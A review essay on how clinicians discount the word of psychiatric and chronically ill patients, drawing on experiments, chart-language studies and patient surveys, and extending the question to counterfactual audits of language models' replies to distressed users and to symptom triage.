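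Garcia and colleagues argue that telling an assistant to be truthful isn't enough, because a model can't tell from one message whether a cartel is after someone, models sometimes state falsehoods themselves, and even a model that knew the truth would still have to decide what to do with it. Depending on the patient, a psychiatrist might acknowledge how much the belief matters to them, challenge it, or change the subject. Psychiatrists generally avoid acting as if the belief were true. Garcia and colleagues think that better prompts and further training can reduce the problem but not remove it, so they propose certifying chatbots for psychiatric use in stages, with the option of withdrawing them.

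Their argument usefully corrects the idea that respecting psychiatric patients means replying to them exactly as one would to anyone else. But it assumes that the typical reply takes the user at their word. Developers can change what is typical, and an assistant trained to be wary of delusions may answer every report of a threat as if it came from someone with paranoia. A journalist or shopkeeper whom a cartel really is threatening could then get advice about managing anxious thoughts. People with schizophrenia can also face real threats. Since the assistant can't tell from a first message which of these users it is talking to, it does better to ask whether they are safe right now and what has happened. These questions are useful to all of them and don't require the assistant to confirm or dismiss the threat.

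## How clinicians treat the word of psychiatric and chronically ill patients

Doctors and nurses miss physical illness in people with psychiatric diagnoses, even though they can examine the patient, order blood tests and read past notes. One reason is diagnostic overshadowing, in which a clinician attributes a new symptom to an existing diagnosis and misses its real cause. Hallyburton (2022), in *Diagnostic overshadowing*, reviewed 25 publications on the subject and concluded that overshadowing probably contributes to the higher death rate among people with mental illness.

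Diagnostic overshadowing isn't always testimonial injustice. A doctor can believe that a patient's head hurts and still attribute the pain to the wrong illness. Doctors can also miss a diagnosis because the patient sought care late or has a disease that is hard to recognise in anybody. A study has to rule out these explanations to show that clinicians gave a patient's word too little weight, and most studies can rule out only some of them.

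### The same symptoms with a different label

*Diagnostic inequalities relating to physical healthcare among people with mental health conditions* (Liberati, Kelly and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment McDonald published in 2003, in which sixty nurses read about an invented man who might be having a heart attack. The descriptions differed in his psychiatric history and were assigned at random to isolate the effect of the label. Nurses who read that he took medication for schizophrenia put the chance of a heart attack at 35% on average, compared with 51% among nurses whose patient took no psychiatric drugs. Medication for anxiety made almost no difference (49.5%).

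The nurses' estimate fell from 51% to 35% when the patient took schizophrenia medication, which roughly halves the odds, from about 1 to 1 to about 1 to 2. That seems hard to justify. Liberati and colleagues cite research that people with mental health conditions have 1.4 to 2 times the general population's risk of obesity, diabetes and cardiovascular disease, which is a reason to raise the estimate. If psychiatric patients also have more harmless chest pain, that would be a reason to lower it, but it would apply most to anxiety, and the nurses didn't lower their estimate for the anxious patient.

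The anxiety result is a reason not to assume that every psychiatric label has the same effect. But it comes from one small experiment, in which nurses gave numerical answers on paper and did not treat any patients.

A 2023 experiment by Isbell, also in the review by Liberati and colleagues, asked 59 physicians to diagnose a complicated case of pernicious anaemia, a blood disorder caused by failing to absorb vitamin B12. When the patient also had depression, 41% of the physicians got it right, compared with 59% when the patient did not. With so few physicians, a gap of that size could easily be chance (p = 0.15). Physicians who ordered few tests were clearly less accurate when the patient had depression, while those who ordered many showed no detectable difference. Tests may protect patients from a doctor's first impression, but the physicians chose how many to order, and those who ordered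 more may have been more careful.

Yamauchi, Shiga and colleagues (2019) report the largest of these experiments in *Influence of psychiatric or social backgrounds on clinical decision making*. They gave 207 trainee doctors at five Japanese hospitals eight cases, all involving 55-year-old men. Each case had a plain version and a version that added either schizophrenia or free medical care for people on welfare to the patient's background. Every trainee saw four cases in the plain version and four with the added background. Six senior doctors decided which choices, such as ordering an electrocardiogram or admitting the patient, were appropriate.

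The trainees made worse decisions when the patient had schizophrenia. Three of the four schizophrenia versions also mentioned frequent hospital visits, but these probably don't explain the result, because three of the four welfare versions mentioned them too and had no clear effect. The difference appeared in cases that described only a symptom, such as chest pain or dizziness. When the text already gave a diagnosis, such as pneumonia, decisions did not differ significantly between patients with schizophrenia and those with no label. This is what overshadowing would predict, because a label can mislead a doctor about the cause only while the cause is still undetermined. The scoring penalised unnecessary tests as well as missing ones, so a lower score doesn't prove that the trainees did too little. However, they liked the patients less when they read the extra background, and doctors who disliked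 a patient tended to order less.

A schizophrenia diagnosis does not change every clinical decision. *Nurses' Experiences of Pain Management for Patients With Diagnosed Mental Health Conditions* reports a study by Sullivan in which clinicians expected a patient with schizophrenia to be worse at following treatment and understanding written materials. They were less likely to refer the patient to a weight-loss programme, but just as likely to refer the patient for pain management or a sleep study. Doctors depend on the patient's word more for pain than for any other complaint, so this counts against the idea that a schizophrenia label leads clinicians to doubt everything the patient says.

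None of these experiments separates a low starting estimate of danger from distrust of what the patient says. To do that, researchers would have to vary what the patient says as well as the label. Suppose that adding "this pain is different" raises doctors' estimate of danger from 20% to 40% for a patient with no psychiatric history. If they start at 10% for a patient with schizophrenia and give the sentence the same weight, they should end at about 23%. If they end at 13%, they have discounted the report.

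### Heart attacks and cancers that doctors found late

Experiments with invented patients can't measure actual harm, so that evidence has to come from real records. Liberati and colleagues found 37 studies that properly compared people with and without mental health conditions. In 29 of them, people with mental health conditions had a significantly higher risk of a missed or late diagnosis. Many of those delays could have begun before the patient saw a doctor. Fifteen studies looked only at what happened after the patient reached care, and Liberati and colleagues count 14 of these as showing a greater risk of error. That count appears to include Isbell's experiment, so it is slightly too high.

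In the study closest to the case of the user with chest pain, Sharp (2022) examined 44,473 hospital encounters for heart attacks in a single American health system. Sharp counted a heart attack as missed if an emergency department had diagnosed the same patient with nonspecific chest pain or breathlessness in the previous 30 days, which was true of 574 encounters. After adjustment for other differences, patients with a mental health condition had 48% higher odds of a miss. Among patients with an anxiety diagnosis, 1.9% of heart attacks were missed, compared with 1.2% among those without one, a difference of seven per 1,000. This is a serious difference for a condition that can be fatal, but about 98% of the patients with anxiety had no such miss.

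Even those seven may be too many. People with panic attacks go to emergency departments with harmless chest pain more often than other people do, so more of them will have made such a visit in the month before a heart attack by coincidence. A 2018 study by Waxman partly addresses this problem. It covered about 1.56 million older Americans and five vascular emergencies, including heart attack, stroke and bleeding around the brain, and compared the number of earlier discharges with the number expected anyway. Depression was still associated with the excess for all five emergencies.

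Results for cancer vary. Among 2,115 English patients who saw a doctor with warning signs of colon cancer, the median time to diagnosis was 224 days for those with a mental health condition and 126 days for the rest. In Denmark, the investigation of lung cancer took just as long for 508 patients with depression as for more than 27,000 without it. One speculative explanation is that a suspicious chest scan sets off the same routine for everybody, whereas bowel symptoms leave the doctor more room for interpretation.

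Records like these show that a delay occurred, but rarely why. A patient may have missed an appointment or had trouble describing the symptom. According to *Psychiatric Emergency or General Emergency*, psychiatric patients often express physical discomfort in a confused way, and worsening psychiatric symptoms can mask the physical problem.

Clinicians themselves give some of the reasons. For *Diagnostic Overshadowing and Other Challenges Involved in the Diagnostic Process*, Shefer, Henderson and colleagues (2014) interviewed 18 doctors and 21 nurses at four British hospitals, who described cases in which mental illness had led to a wrong diagnosis or late treatment. A family doctor quoted in *Using the capabilities approach to understand inequality in primary health-care services* said it is easier to think that such patients' complaints "are not genuine", even when they are. Other family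 doctors, in *General practitioners’ experiences of providing somatic care*, blamed short appointments, and some also had to spend time persuading specialists that a referral was for a physical problem and not for the mental illness. Interviews can't establish how common these problems are, but these clinicians were describing failures of their own profession, which makes their accounts harder to dismiss as patients' misunderstandings.

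*The Hidden Dangers of Diagnostic Overshadowing in Psychiatric Patients* (Mandras, Comsa and Manea, 2025) describes a 72-year-old woman with many psychiatric admissions, mostly for depression and somatisation (physical symptoms that doctors attribute to psychological distress). When she developed chest pain, numb legs and digestive trouble, the internal medicine team attributed them to her psychiatric conditions, and she got the right care late.

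*Barking dogs seldom bite?* (Gonçalves Cerejeira, Burón and colleagues, 2021) describes a 57-year-old man with factitious disorder, a diagnosis for people who fake or produce their own symptoms. He came to the emergency department disoriented and with confused speech, and the staff misdiagnosed him because of his psychiatric history. If any diagnosis justifies doubting a patient's word, factitious disorder does. But the staff's mistake went beyond doubting his word, because the diagnosis was a much weaker reason to ignore confusion that other people could see and hear.

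### "Claims", "insists" and "poor historian"

Doctors' notes offer more direct evidence of disbelief than missed diagnoses, which are rare and have many causes, because doctors write down what patients tell them and choose how to word it. Beach, Saha and colleagues (2021), in *Testimonial Injustice*, read 600 notes from an American clinic and identified three signs of doubt. A doctor may put the patient's word in quotation marks (a "reaction" to a drug), use a verb such as "claims" or "insists", or report a symptom as hearsay, as in "she says her knee hurts" where "her knee hurts" would do. They then used software to search 9,251 notes about 3,374 patients. Notes about Black patients had 25% higher odds of containing a doubting word than notes about White patients, and 48% higher odds of containing a quotation. Notes about women differed from notes about men only in having more quotations.

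Quotation marks and hearsay wording are ambiguous, since a doctor may quote a patient to be accurate. Beach, Harrigian and colleagues (2025), in *Racial bias in clinician assessment of patient credibility*, therefore dropped both and trained a classifier to judge doubting words in context. They counted "He insists he has stopped drinking" as doubt, but not "He insists on being seen by a cardiologist", which portrays the man as demanding rather than untruthful. They also counted phrases such as "poor historian", medical slang for a patient who can't give a clear account. Some doctors suspect that the problem is often the way a colleague took the history.

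Of 13 million notes, 0.82% contained language doubting the patient. The odds of a note containing it were 29% higher for Black patients than for White patients, after the researchers adjusted for severe mental illness, addiction, insurance and type of department. They adjusted for severe mental illness because it was also associated with doubting language, but they did not report how strongly.

*Physician Attitudes Embedded Within Electronic Medical Records* compares internal medicine notes on 511 patients with schizophrenia, bipolar disorder or psychotic depression with notes on 511 patients without these conditions, matched by age, sex and race.

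| What the notes expressed | Serious mental illness | Matched controls |
|---|---|---|
| Any negative attitude | 18.0% | 11.7% |
| Frustration | 5.7% | 2.2% |
| Doubt about the patient's credibility | 5.1% | 1.8% |
| Any positive attitude | 37.0% | 34.4% |
| Compliments or approval | 16.8% | 8.0% |
| Shared decision-making | 8.2% | 4.7% |

Doubt was almost three times as common for the patients with mental illness, at about 26 patients compared with 9. Doctors also complimented these patients twice as often, which contempt alone wouldn't explain. The compliments may have been sincere, or the doctors may have expected less and been pleasantly surprised. Beach and colleagues raise the second possibility to explain why clinicians praised Asian patients as good historians more often than they praised White patients.

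*Application of CARE-SD text classifier tools* (2025), a study of hospital records in the large research collection MIMIC-III, also found more doubting language in the charts of patients with various mental health conditions.

These results partly answer Nielsen and colleagues' complaint about missing evidence. The records show that doctors write differently about people with serious mental illness, but not that the difference is unjust. A doctor who writes that a patient "claims" to take his tablets may have a blood test showing that he doesn't. Beach and colleagues accept that failing to question a false or misremembered account can be dangerous, and they don't accuse any individual doctor of bias for using one of these words. Estimates of the size of the problem also depend heavily on how it is defined. *Efficient Detection of Stigmatizing Language in Electronic Health Records via In-Context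 Learning* cites a study that found stigmatising language in 43 to 59% of hospital notes, but the definition of stigma included blame and negative labels as well as doubt.

Searching doctors' notes for disrespectful words also can't reveal what the doctor left out. Sakakibara cites fieldwork by Tanya Luhrmann, who found that new psychiatric trainees wrote long summaries of their interviews at first and shorter ones as their training went on. Some of that is skill, but if a patient mentions a numb foot and the doctor leaves it out, the note will still look respectful.

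The wording of a medical note can affect how other clinicians treat the patient. In *Do Words Matter?*, Goddu, O'Conor and colleagues (2018) randomly assigned 413 medical students and trainee doctors to read either a neutral or a stigmatising note about the same invented patient, a 28-year-old man with sickle cell disease, which causes attacks of severe pain. Readers of the stigmatising note had worse attitudes towards him (20.6 compared with 25.6 on a scale from 7 to 35). The trainee doctors who read it also chose weaker pain treatment (5.56 compared with 6.22 on a scale from 2 to 7). Because the notes were assigned at random, these differences can be attributed to the wording. However, the patient had no psychiatric diagnosis, and the stigmatising note did more than express doubt, so the experiment didn't isolate the effect of a doubting word such as "claims".

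Patients may find it hard to correct their notes. *Charting Practices to Protect Against Malpractice* describes a court case in which a physician recorded that a woman had a history of substance abuse, although she denied it and offered proof. The entry stayed, and she won $1.5 million after an insurer refused her life insurance because of it.

An entry can also make a patient look safer than she is. *Implying implausibility and undermining versus accepting peoples’ experiences of suicidal ideation* mentions a patient whose suicide attempt staff redescribed as "impulsive", although she disagreed. The next clinician to read a softened account may not recognise the risk. Even staff who worry about suicide can discount a report of danger, as they did here.

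### Patients who say that nobody believed them

In *‘I still can’t forget those words’*, Sloan, Bosley and colleagues (2025) analysed two surveys, of 1,543 and 1,853 people with lupus and other autoimmune rheumatic diseases, in which the immune system attacks the body's own tissues. Many said a doctor had told them, before or after the correct diagnosis, that their symptoms were psychosomatic or psychiatric.

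The earlier survey compared 347 people who reported a psychosomatic or psychiatric misdiagnosis with 348 whose doctors had mistaken their illness for a different physical disease. The comparison is useful because both groups had been misdiagnosed. The first group had less trust in their family doctor, their rheumatologist and the health service, and 55% of them said the misdiagnosis had left them with a long-term distrust of clinicians.

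The later survey contains signs of testimonial smothering. People who reported a psychosomatic or psychiatric misdiagnosis were more likely than other patients to say they underplayed their physical and mental symptoms. In interviews and written answers, patients often said they did this because they feared doctors would disbelieve them again. In the earlier survey, however, patients with a psychosomatic or psychiatric misdiagnosis were more willing to tell clinicians about mental health symptoms than patients with a physical misdiagnosis, and they were no worse at taking their medication.

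Sloan and colleagues could not verify the misdiagnoses, and they recruited online, partly through support groups, where people with bad experiences may be overrepresented. More than nine in ten respondents were women. The later survey gives some evidence that these patients objected to a particular explanation of their pain and fatigue rather than to psychiatry as such. Of those who had received a diagnosis of depression, 86% thought it was correct. Only 7% accepted a diagnosis of psychosomatic symptoms.

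Lupus patients can often eventually point to a blood test, but people with ME/CFS (myalgic encephalomyelitis, or chronic fatigue syndrome) have no agreed test. *ME/CFS and the emotional toll of persistent disbelief* summarises an argument by Blease, Carel and Geraghty that ME/CFS patients suffer both testimonial and hermeneutical injustice because clinicians who don't know the illness, or don't believe in it, fail to take their symptoms seriously.

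An interview in *Undermine Sufferers' Testimonies to Avoid Social Impacts of Pain* shows that doctors' disbelief can be hard to distinguish from ignorance. A patient with chronic fatigue syndrome took specialised test results to hospital doctors, who admitted that they didn't understand the illness and suggested coming back in 20 years, when they might be able to interpret the results. The patient found them very sceptical, but it is better for doctors to admit that they can't interpret results than to attribute the illness to stress. People with endometriosis and long COVID describe similar encounters, although we can't use figures from lupus patients to estimate how often they occur in those illnesses.

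Byrne (2020), in *Striking the balance with epistemic injustice in healthcare*, uses ME/CFS to illustrate the worry that steps to avoid epistemic injustice can get in the way of understanding and treating a complicated illness. For example, a doctor who is afraid of seeming dismissive may never ask an exhausted patient about low mood, and so miss a treatable depression. Asking does no harm if the doctor also keeps investigating the exhaustion.

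According to *Chronic pain diagnoses and opioid dispensings among insured individuals*, people with major depression or bipolar disorder were more likely than matched controls to have a chronic pain diagnosis, while people with schizophrenia were less likely. If doctors dismissed pain in all psychiatric patients, every group should have had fewer diagnoses. Doctors may be overlooking pain in people with schizophrenia, but some evidence suggests that these patients are less sensitive to pain, and antipsychotic drugs may relieve it.

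A nurse quoted in *Nurses' Experiences of Pain Management for Patients With Diagnosed Mental Health Conditions* describes quickly starting morphine for a patient with schizophrenia, based on what the patient said. The patient had cancer that had spread to the bones, and a report of pain is easier to believe when a scan already explains it.

Interviews and surveys can show that people felt disbelieved and what they did afterwards, but not what the doctor thought. A patient may mistake a doctor's hurry for disbelief. Still, some accounts suggest that the diagnostic label itself contributed. In *Although I’m mentally ill*, a participant with diagnoses of borderline personality disorder and cannabis abuse, who had dealt with a youth welfare office and a court, noticed a change in people as soon as the diagnosis came out.

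### How often the patients are right

Whether any of this doubt was unwarranted depends on how accurate these patients' reports are. The studies of missed heart attacks give part of the answer. They cover patients who went to an emergency department with chest pain or breathlessness and were in hospital with a heart attack within a month. In most of these cases, the complaint was probably about something real. But the researchers started from people who had heart attacks and looked backwards, so they left out patients who reported the same symptoms and were fine. We would need to count those patients too to know how far to trust a report of chest pain.

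*Psychiatric Emergency or General Emergency* cites an estimate that 34 to 50% of psychiatric patients in emergency departments also have a medical disease. That disease may not be causing the symptom that brought them in, but the estimate is high enough that a probable psychiatric cause is a poor reason to stop looking for a medical one.

Patients can also be unreliable in specific ways, such as in how they remember what a doctor told them about illness. *Why Reassurance Fails in Patients with Unexplained Symptoms* describes an experiment in which people received a doctor's assessment of some abdominal complaints and were later asked how likely the doctor had thought a medical cause was. Healthy people remembered a very low probability, while patients with unexplained physical symptoms remembered a significantly higher one. The patients' general memory was as good as anyone's, and they did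 not differ from others when they recalled likelihoods about a social rejection or a neutral event.

The experiment is a good reason for caution about patients' accounts of what a doctor told them, but not about their other testimony. If a user with many unexplained symptoms writes "my doctor thinks it could be my heart", an assistant that relies on this may be giving it too much credibility, and would do well to ask what the doctor's letter says. The experiment gives no reason to doubt the same user's report that their chest hurts.

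Side effects and victimisation are harder to check. A scale can confirm that a patient has gained weight on a new drug, but only the patient can feel the inner restlessness that some antipsychotics cause. Timing can help to show whether the drug is responsible, for instance if the restlessness began when the dose went up and eased when it came down. Many assaults are never reported to the police, so the lack of a police report is weak evidence that no assault happened. Researchers can ask the same person twice, months apart, but the person may give the same wrong answer both times. The studies of doctors' wording did not check patients' statements about such things against independent evidence, so they don't show how often the doctors' doubt was mistaken.

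Lavalle and colleagues, who are reviewing the research on psychosis and epistemic injustice, describe the empirical evidence as sparse. Until there is more, it makes sense to judge each of a patient's claims separately, since someone with false beliefs about his neighbours may still report a knee problem accurately.

The case for calling a discount unwarranted is therefore strongest when the diagnosis has no evident bearing on the symptom. In McDonald's experiment, the nurses' patient had the same symptoms whichever medication he took, and schizophrenia gives no evident reason to think a heart attack less likely. Panic disorder does bear on chest pain, and no study here shows how large a discount would be reasonable in that case.

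### What software could pick up from all this

Software is most likely to inherit the habits that doctors put in writing, and *Detecting stigmatizing language in clinical notes with large language models* warns that AI-generated notes reflect the biases of the human-written text behind them. A general assistant probably learns little from private hospital records and more from textbooks, published case reports and patient forums, which differ in how they present patients' accounts. A forum full of people whose doctors wrongly blamed their symptoms on anxiety could teach a model to side with the patient every time, which would be a problem for a user who really is having a panic attack.

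The effect that Goddu and colleagues found could also occur in AI assistants, which may read a clinical note or a stored summary of earlier chats before replying. If the summary includes "user claims to have chest pain", someone else's doubt influences the assistant before it replies. The user may never see the summary and so have no chance to object to it.

Other causes are specific to the clinic. Clinicians can get tired at the end of a night shift, run out of time in a ten-minute appointment or come to dread a patient who visits every week. An AI assistant has none of these problems, but it may still imitate the writing of people who do. Patients' own habits, however, can carry over to conversations with an assistant. Someone who has learned to underplay symptoms with doctors may do the same there, or may feel freer to talk because no doctor is present.

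In Isbell's experiment, the harm from the depression label occurred among physicians who ordered few tests. A chat assistant can't order tests, but it can ask more questions or refer the person to someone who can do the tests. It is less likely to do either if the label has already led it to assume a psychiatric cause.

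## Experiments that change who is speaking and keep the complaint the same

Researchers can test the effect of a label more cleanly on a language model than on a doctor. In McDonald's experiment with the possible heart attack, each nurse read only one version of the patient, so the experiment compared different nurses. Researchers can give the same model both versions, with and without schizophrenia medication, and it will have no memory of the first when it reads the second. In this kind of test, called a counterfactual audit, researchers send a model the same message many times and change one fact about the speaker.

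Most models generate words partly at random, so two replies can differ even when the messages are identical. Researchers therefore repeat each version many times or switch the randomness off. Adding any sentence can also change a reply, so a careful audit includes bland facts, such as "I'm a teacher", to show how much change to expect. If changing the fact being tested makes a bigger difference than randomness and an added sentence would explain, the fact caused the extra difference.

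Some facts about a speaker should change the advice, so the audit doesn't show that the difference is wrong. A model that gave men and women the same answer about a missed period would do very well on an audit of gender bias, even though the answers should differ.

### One added sentence about identity

Goel, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *CompAlssionate Other*, audited replies to people in severe distress. They took 654 posts by people with suicidal thoughts from r/SuicideWatch (a Reddit support forum), 500 similar posts from a second collection about self-harm, and 153 forum posts about loneliness that did not mention suicide. They left out any post that already mentioned the writer's race, religion, sexuality, gender identity, disability or immigration status.

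They then made 16 versions of each post, 15 with a single sentence added at the front and one without. Nine of the added sentences disclosed a marginalised identity ("I'm Black.", "I'm an immigrant."), four disclosed a majority identity ("I'm White.", "I'm straight."), and two identified the writer only as a student or a teacher. Six models answered every version under two sets of instructions, producing about 250,000 replies.

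Under the simpler instructions, which asked for a helpful and empathetic reply, the writer's identity made almost no difference to safety. For each model, the rates of recognising the suicide risk and of giving a crisis line or similar resource each differed by less than two percentage points between marginalised and majority identities. The differences between models were much larger, with Phi-4-mini recognising the risk in about 50% of its replies and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 96 to 98%.

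Older models may have been less even-handed. According to the Financial Times' *AI medical tools downplay symptoms in women and ethnic minorities*, researchers at MIT's Jameel Clinic found that GPT-4 and other models showed less compassion to Black and Asian people seeking mental health support. Goel and colleagues suggest that such gaps may have shrunk as safety training improved. That's plausible, but the two groups also measured different things.

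Identity did affect how the models explained the distress. Goel and colleagues recorded every reply that presented the writer's identity as a cause of their distress. The posts themselves did not mention identity, so these attributions were unsupported. On the self-harm posts, Qwen3.5-9B did this in 8.9% of its replies to marginalised writers and 0.2% of its replies to majority writers, and Gemini 3.8 Flash did it in 8.7% and 0.3%. The gap was about half as large for both models on the suicidal posts from Reddit. The other four models had small gaps or none.

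The averages hide large differences between identities. These are the results for some of the added sentences on the Reddit posts, pooled across all six models:

| Added sentence | Identity blamed, suicidal posts | Identity blamed, lonely posts | Identity-specific help offered, suicidal posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I'm an immigrant." | 5.1% | 14.3% | 0.8% |
| "I'm trans." | 3.5% | 8.6% | 19.0% |
| "I'm Black." | 2.1% | 6.6% | 8.3% |
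| "I'm disabled." | 1.4% | 7.0% | 0.7% |
| "I'm Muslim." | 0.3% | 0.7% | 8.7% |
| "I'm White." | 0.2% | 0.3% | 0.2% |
| None | 0.6% | 0.4% | 0.5% |

Immigrants fared worst. Gemini 3.8 Flash linked their distress to being an immigrant in 14% of its replies to the suicidal Reddit posts and 34% of its replies to the self-harm posts. The models hardly ever offered immigrants anything specific to them, though a legal advice service or a migrants' charity would be an obvious suggestion if immigration really were the problem. They did often refer trans writers to organisations such as Trans Lifeline.

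Goel and colleagues had another model, GPT-5-nano, judge the replies, and the bottom row shows that it sometimes flagged a reply for blaming an identity when the writer hadn't disclosed one. This happened in 1.7% of Gemini's replies to the suicidal posts, so gaps of a percentage point or less, such as the one for Llama-3.1-8B, could be noise. The immigrant results are far too large to be noise. One of the researchers also checked 50 of GPT-5-nano's verdicts and agreed with 49.

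### What disappeared from the replies

In the paired replies, an unsupported attribution can displace something the writer said. One writer was struggling not to self-harm after surgery and was worried about the rent and a relationship. The reply mentioned "financial worries" when the post began "I'm White", but when the post began "I'm an immigrant", the same sentence of the reply mentioned "your immigration status" instead.

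Another writer wanted to die and was worried about their husband's reaction. The model told the "straight" version that they seemed ashamed of their emotions and the "bisexual" version that they seemed ashamed of their bisexuality. A third writer had always supported friends who never noticed that the writer was struggling too. The model told the "Black" version of this writer that people often expect Black people to be the strong ones.

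In the first pair, the model ignored something the writer had reported and added something they hadn't. It discounted the writer's account of their own worries, which they know better than anyone else. Other replies only added a theory, such as one to a "trans" writer that mentioned gender dysphoria alongside severe depression. Goel and colleagues counted both kinds together, so their percentages don't show how often the model ignored a writer's own explanation.

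Mentioning a fact about oneself wasn't enough for the replies to treat it as the cause of the distress. Students and teachers also began with a fact about themselves, and both have stressful lives, yet for every model, at most 1.4% of replies gave studying or teaching as the cause. This weakens one possible defense of the models, which is that people usually mention facts because they are relevant, so someone who begins a cry for help with "I'm an immigrant" might well want the reader to connect the two.

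A better defence is that discrimination does harm people's mental health, so some of these guesses would be right. Goel and colleagues accept this, and say a correct guess could make a person feel understood. They object to a model asserting the connection when the user has given no evidence for it. They borrow the term "compassionate othering" from research on medical students, who wrote about refugee patients with sympathy but saw them mainly in terms of presumed hardship. The models' replies were sympathetic too, so a safety test that looks for hostility or missing helplines would pass them.

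### A clinician's instructions

In the second set of instructions, written with a clinician, Goel and colleagues told each model to sort the post silently into one of three levels of concern. At the highest level, the model had to write a reply of under about 150 words that expressed concern, acknowledged the person's distress, gave the emergency and crisis numbers, encouraged them to contact someone they trust, and asked whether they were safe. It was not allowed to offer advice, coping exercises or help with solving problems.

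With these instructions, the models gave crisis resources in 93 to 100% of replies. Attributions to marginalised identities fell from 1.9% to 0.3% on the suicidal Reddit posts and from 3.6% to 0.8% on the self-harm posts. The instructions don't mention identity, so the most likely reason is that a short, scripted reply has little room for theories about causes. Consistent with this, under the simpler instructions the models blamed marginalised identities about three times as often in replies to lonely posts (5.8%) as in replies to suicidal posts, possibly because there was less crisis advice to give.

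The script has drawbacks, though. The models also referred to people's identities less in general, including when a reference might have helped. The instructions put anyone who mentions a past suicide attempt at the highest level, so a user who writes "I tried to kill myself ten years ago, I'm safe now, but I'm lonely" would get the crisis script, which would not address most of what they had said.

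The instructions also seem to have been less helpful to disabled writers, who are the group in this audit closest to people with chronic illness. On the suicidal posts, Gemini's rate of blaming immigration fell from 14.4% to 0.3%. But Qwen3.5-9B's rate of blaming disability fell only from 3.4% to 2.8%, and the rate for MedGemma, a medical model, rose from 1.4% to 1.8%. The disability rates each represent between 9 and 22 of 654 posts, so these differences could be due to chance.

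Goel and colleagues tested only a model's first reply, so their audit can't show whether a model would drop its theory once the user corrected it. The posts were in English, the resources were mostly American, and most of the six models were small. Real users also tend to reveal who they are gradually, in the middle of a longer story.

### The same headache at 25

The right safety advice was fairly clear in the posts that Goel and colleagues used. Wong (2026), in *Gender-Dependent Diagnostic Substitution in LLM Medical Triage*, chose a physical complaint with several possible causes and found that the advice itself changed. The speaker describes a two-week headache that painkillers don't help, along with blurred vision, nausea most mornings and spots before the eyes. Wong added a sentence giving the speaker's age and sex and sent each version to three models 30 times, for a total of 630 trials.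 The models had to give a diagnosis, a severity score and one of three actions: the emergency room, a doctor's appointment or self-care.

The table shows how often each model chose the emergency room.

| Speaker | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Man, 25 | 23.3% | 96.7% | 66.7% |
| Woman, 25 | 0% | 6.7% | 6.7% |
| Man, 38 | 33.3% | 100% | 93.3% |
| Woman, 38 | 0% | 100% | 73.3% |
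| Age 38, sex not given | 16.7% | 100% | 100% |
| Man, 65 | 90.0% | 100% | 100% |
| Woman, 65 | 90.0% | 100% | 100% |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 told nearly all the 25-year-old men to go to the emergency room, but hardly any of the women. Average severity scores stayed between 7 and 9 out of 10 for everyone, so the models did not rate the women's symptoms as milder. They accepted the report but gave different advice, much as some doctors believe a psychiatric patient's pain but blame the wrong illness.

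Wong attributes the gap to idiopathic intracranial hypertension (IIH), a condition in which pressure builds up inside the skull for no known reason. It is five to nine times as common in women as in men and mostly affects women of childbearing age. Wong argues that the models settled on IIH for young women and chose a doctor's appointment because doctors usually manage IIH outside hospital. For men, they still considered a tumour or other mass possible, which made the case an emergency. The gap vanished at age 65, when IIH is rare.

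This explanation fits some results better than others. Gemini mentioned a possible mass in 87% of its replies to 25-year-old women but sent none of these women to the emergency room. GPT-5.4-mini mentioned a mass less often to men of 38 than to men of 25, but sent more of the older men there. The gap probably comes partly from the diagnosis and partly from age and other associations.

### Whether a true statistic excuses the gap

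Young women get idiopathic intracranial hypertension (IIH) much more often than young men, so a model that considers the user's sex is relying on a real difference. We need to know whether that difference supports the advice.

To use invented numbers, suppose 100 young men have these symptoms. Ten have IIH, ten have a tumour or a blood clot, and 80 have something less serious. Suppose the numbers for young women are the same, except that IIH is seven times as common. Then 70 women have IIH, ten have a tumour or clot, and 80 have something less serious, for a total of 160 women with these symptoms.

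A woman in this group is less likely than a man to have a tumour or clot (about 6% compared with 10%). But IIH can destroy sight if it isn't treated promptly, and 50% of the women have some condition that needs urgent attention, compared with 20% of the men. If IIH is urgent, as Wong says, the statistic is a reason to hurry the women more than the men.

If IIH could safely wait a few days, the lower chance of a tumour might justify somewhat less urgency for women. That difference could even produce a gap as large as Claude's, because when a model has to pick one of three actions, a modest difference in its estimate can lead to an all-or-nothing difference in its advice. For example, a model that chose the emergency room whenever the chance of a tumour or clot was above 8% would send every man in the example and none of the women. The size of the gap is therefore weak evidence of how differently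 the model assessed the two patients.

Wong did not ask any doctors what they would have advised, so the audit can't show whether the models sent too few women or too many men. The three options were also crude, since many of the replies that told women to make an appointment added that they needed urgent or prompt assessment. A real assistant could have asked questions first, for example about the person's weight and medication, and the answers might have been more informative than the person's sex.

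Running one prompt 30 times shows how consistently a model responds to that prompt, but it isn't the same as testing 30 patients. A different headache, or the same one described in other words, might produce a smaller gap. The evidence for Gemini at age 25 is also weaker than the paper's abstract suggests, because the abstract gives p < 0.001 for all three models but the paper's table gives 0.011 for that comparison.

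Other audits suggest that Wong's headache is not an isolated case. The Financial Times also reports research from the Jameel Clinic in which GPT-4, Llama 3 and Palmyra-Med, a medical model, recommended much less care for female patients and suggested that some of them treat themselves at home. Goel and colleagues cite *Sociodemographic biases in medical decision making by large language models* (Omar and colleagues, 2025) as evidence that clinical recommendations vary with a patient's demographic group. *Curbside Chatbots* (Flathers, Noorily and colleagues, 2026) reviews earlier work in which demographic labels changed how often models suggested urgent care, invasive treatment and mental health services. If a model suggested a psychiatric assessment for a physical complaint because of the patient's group, that would be very close to diagnostic overshadowing.

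### Unclear cases

Demographic labels seem to have the most influence when the symptoms leave the diagnosis unclear. McCalla, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Bias in Large Language Model Diagnosis of Eating Disorders*, wrote 1,152 short case descriptions and gave them to ten models. Half described clear anorexia, and half were vague, for example describing the weight lost as "a noticeable amount of weight" instead of giving a percentage. The descriptions in each matched pair differed only in a detail such as race, sex, age or income.

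The models diagnosed anorexia in nearly all of the clear cases, whoever the patient was. In the vague cases, the odds of a depression diagnosis were about six times as high for Black patients as for White patients with the same description, and more than nine times as high for Latine patients.

Odds ratios sound more dramatic than the probabilities behind them, but six times the odds is still a very large difference for a change of one word. If a White patient had a 30% chance of a depression diagnosis (an invented figure), a Black patient with six times the odds would have a chance of about 72%.

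This resembles the result for the Japanese trainee doctors, who made worse decisions for patients with schizophrenia when the case described only a symptom. But the models also showed patterns that nobody could have predicted from studies of clinicians. McCalla and colleagues describe the usual clinical stereotype of anorexia as a thin, White, affluent girl, yet the models were less likely to diagnose it in female patients than in male ones, and more likely in Asian patients than in White ones.

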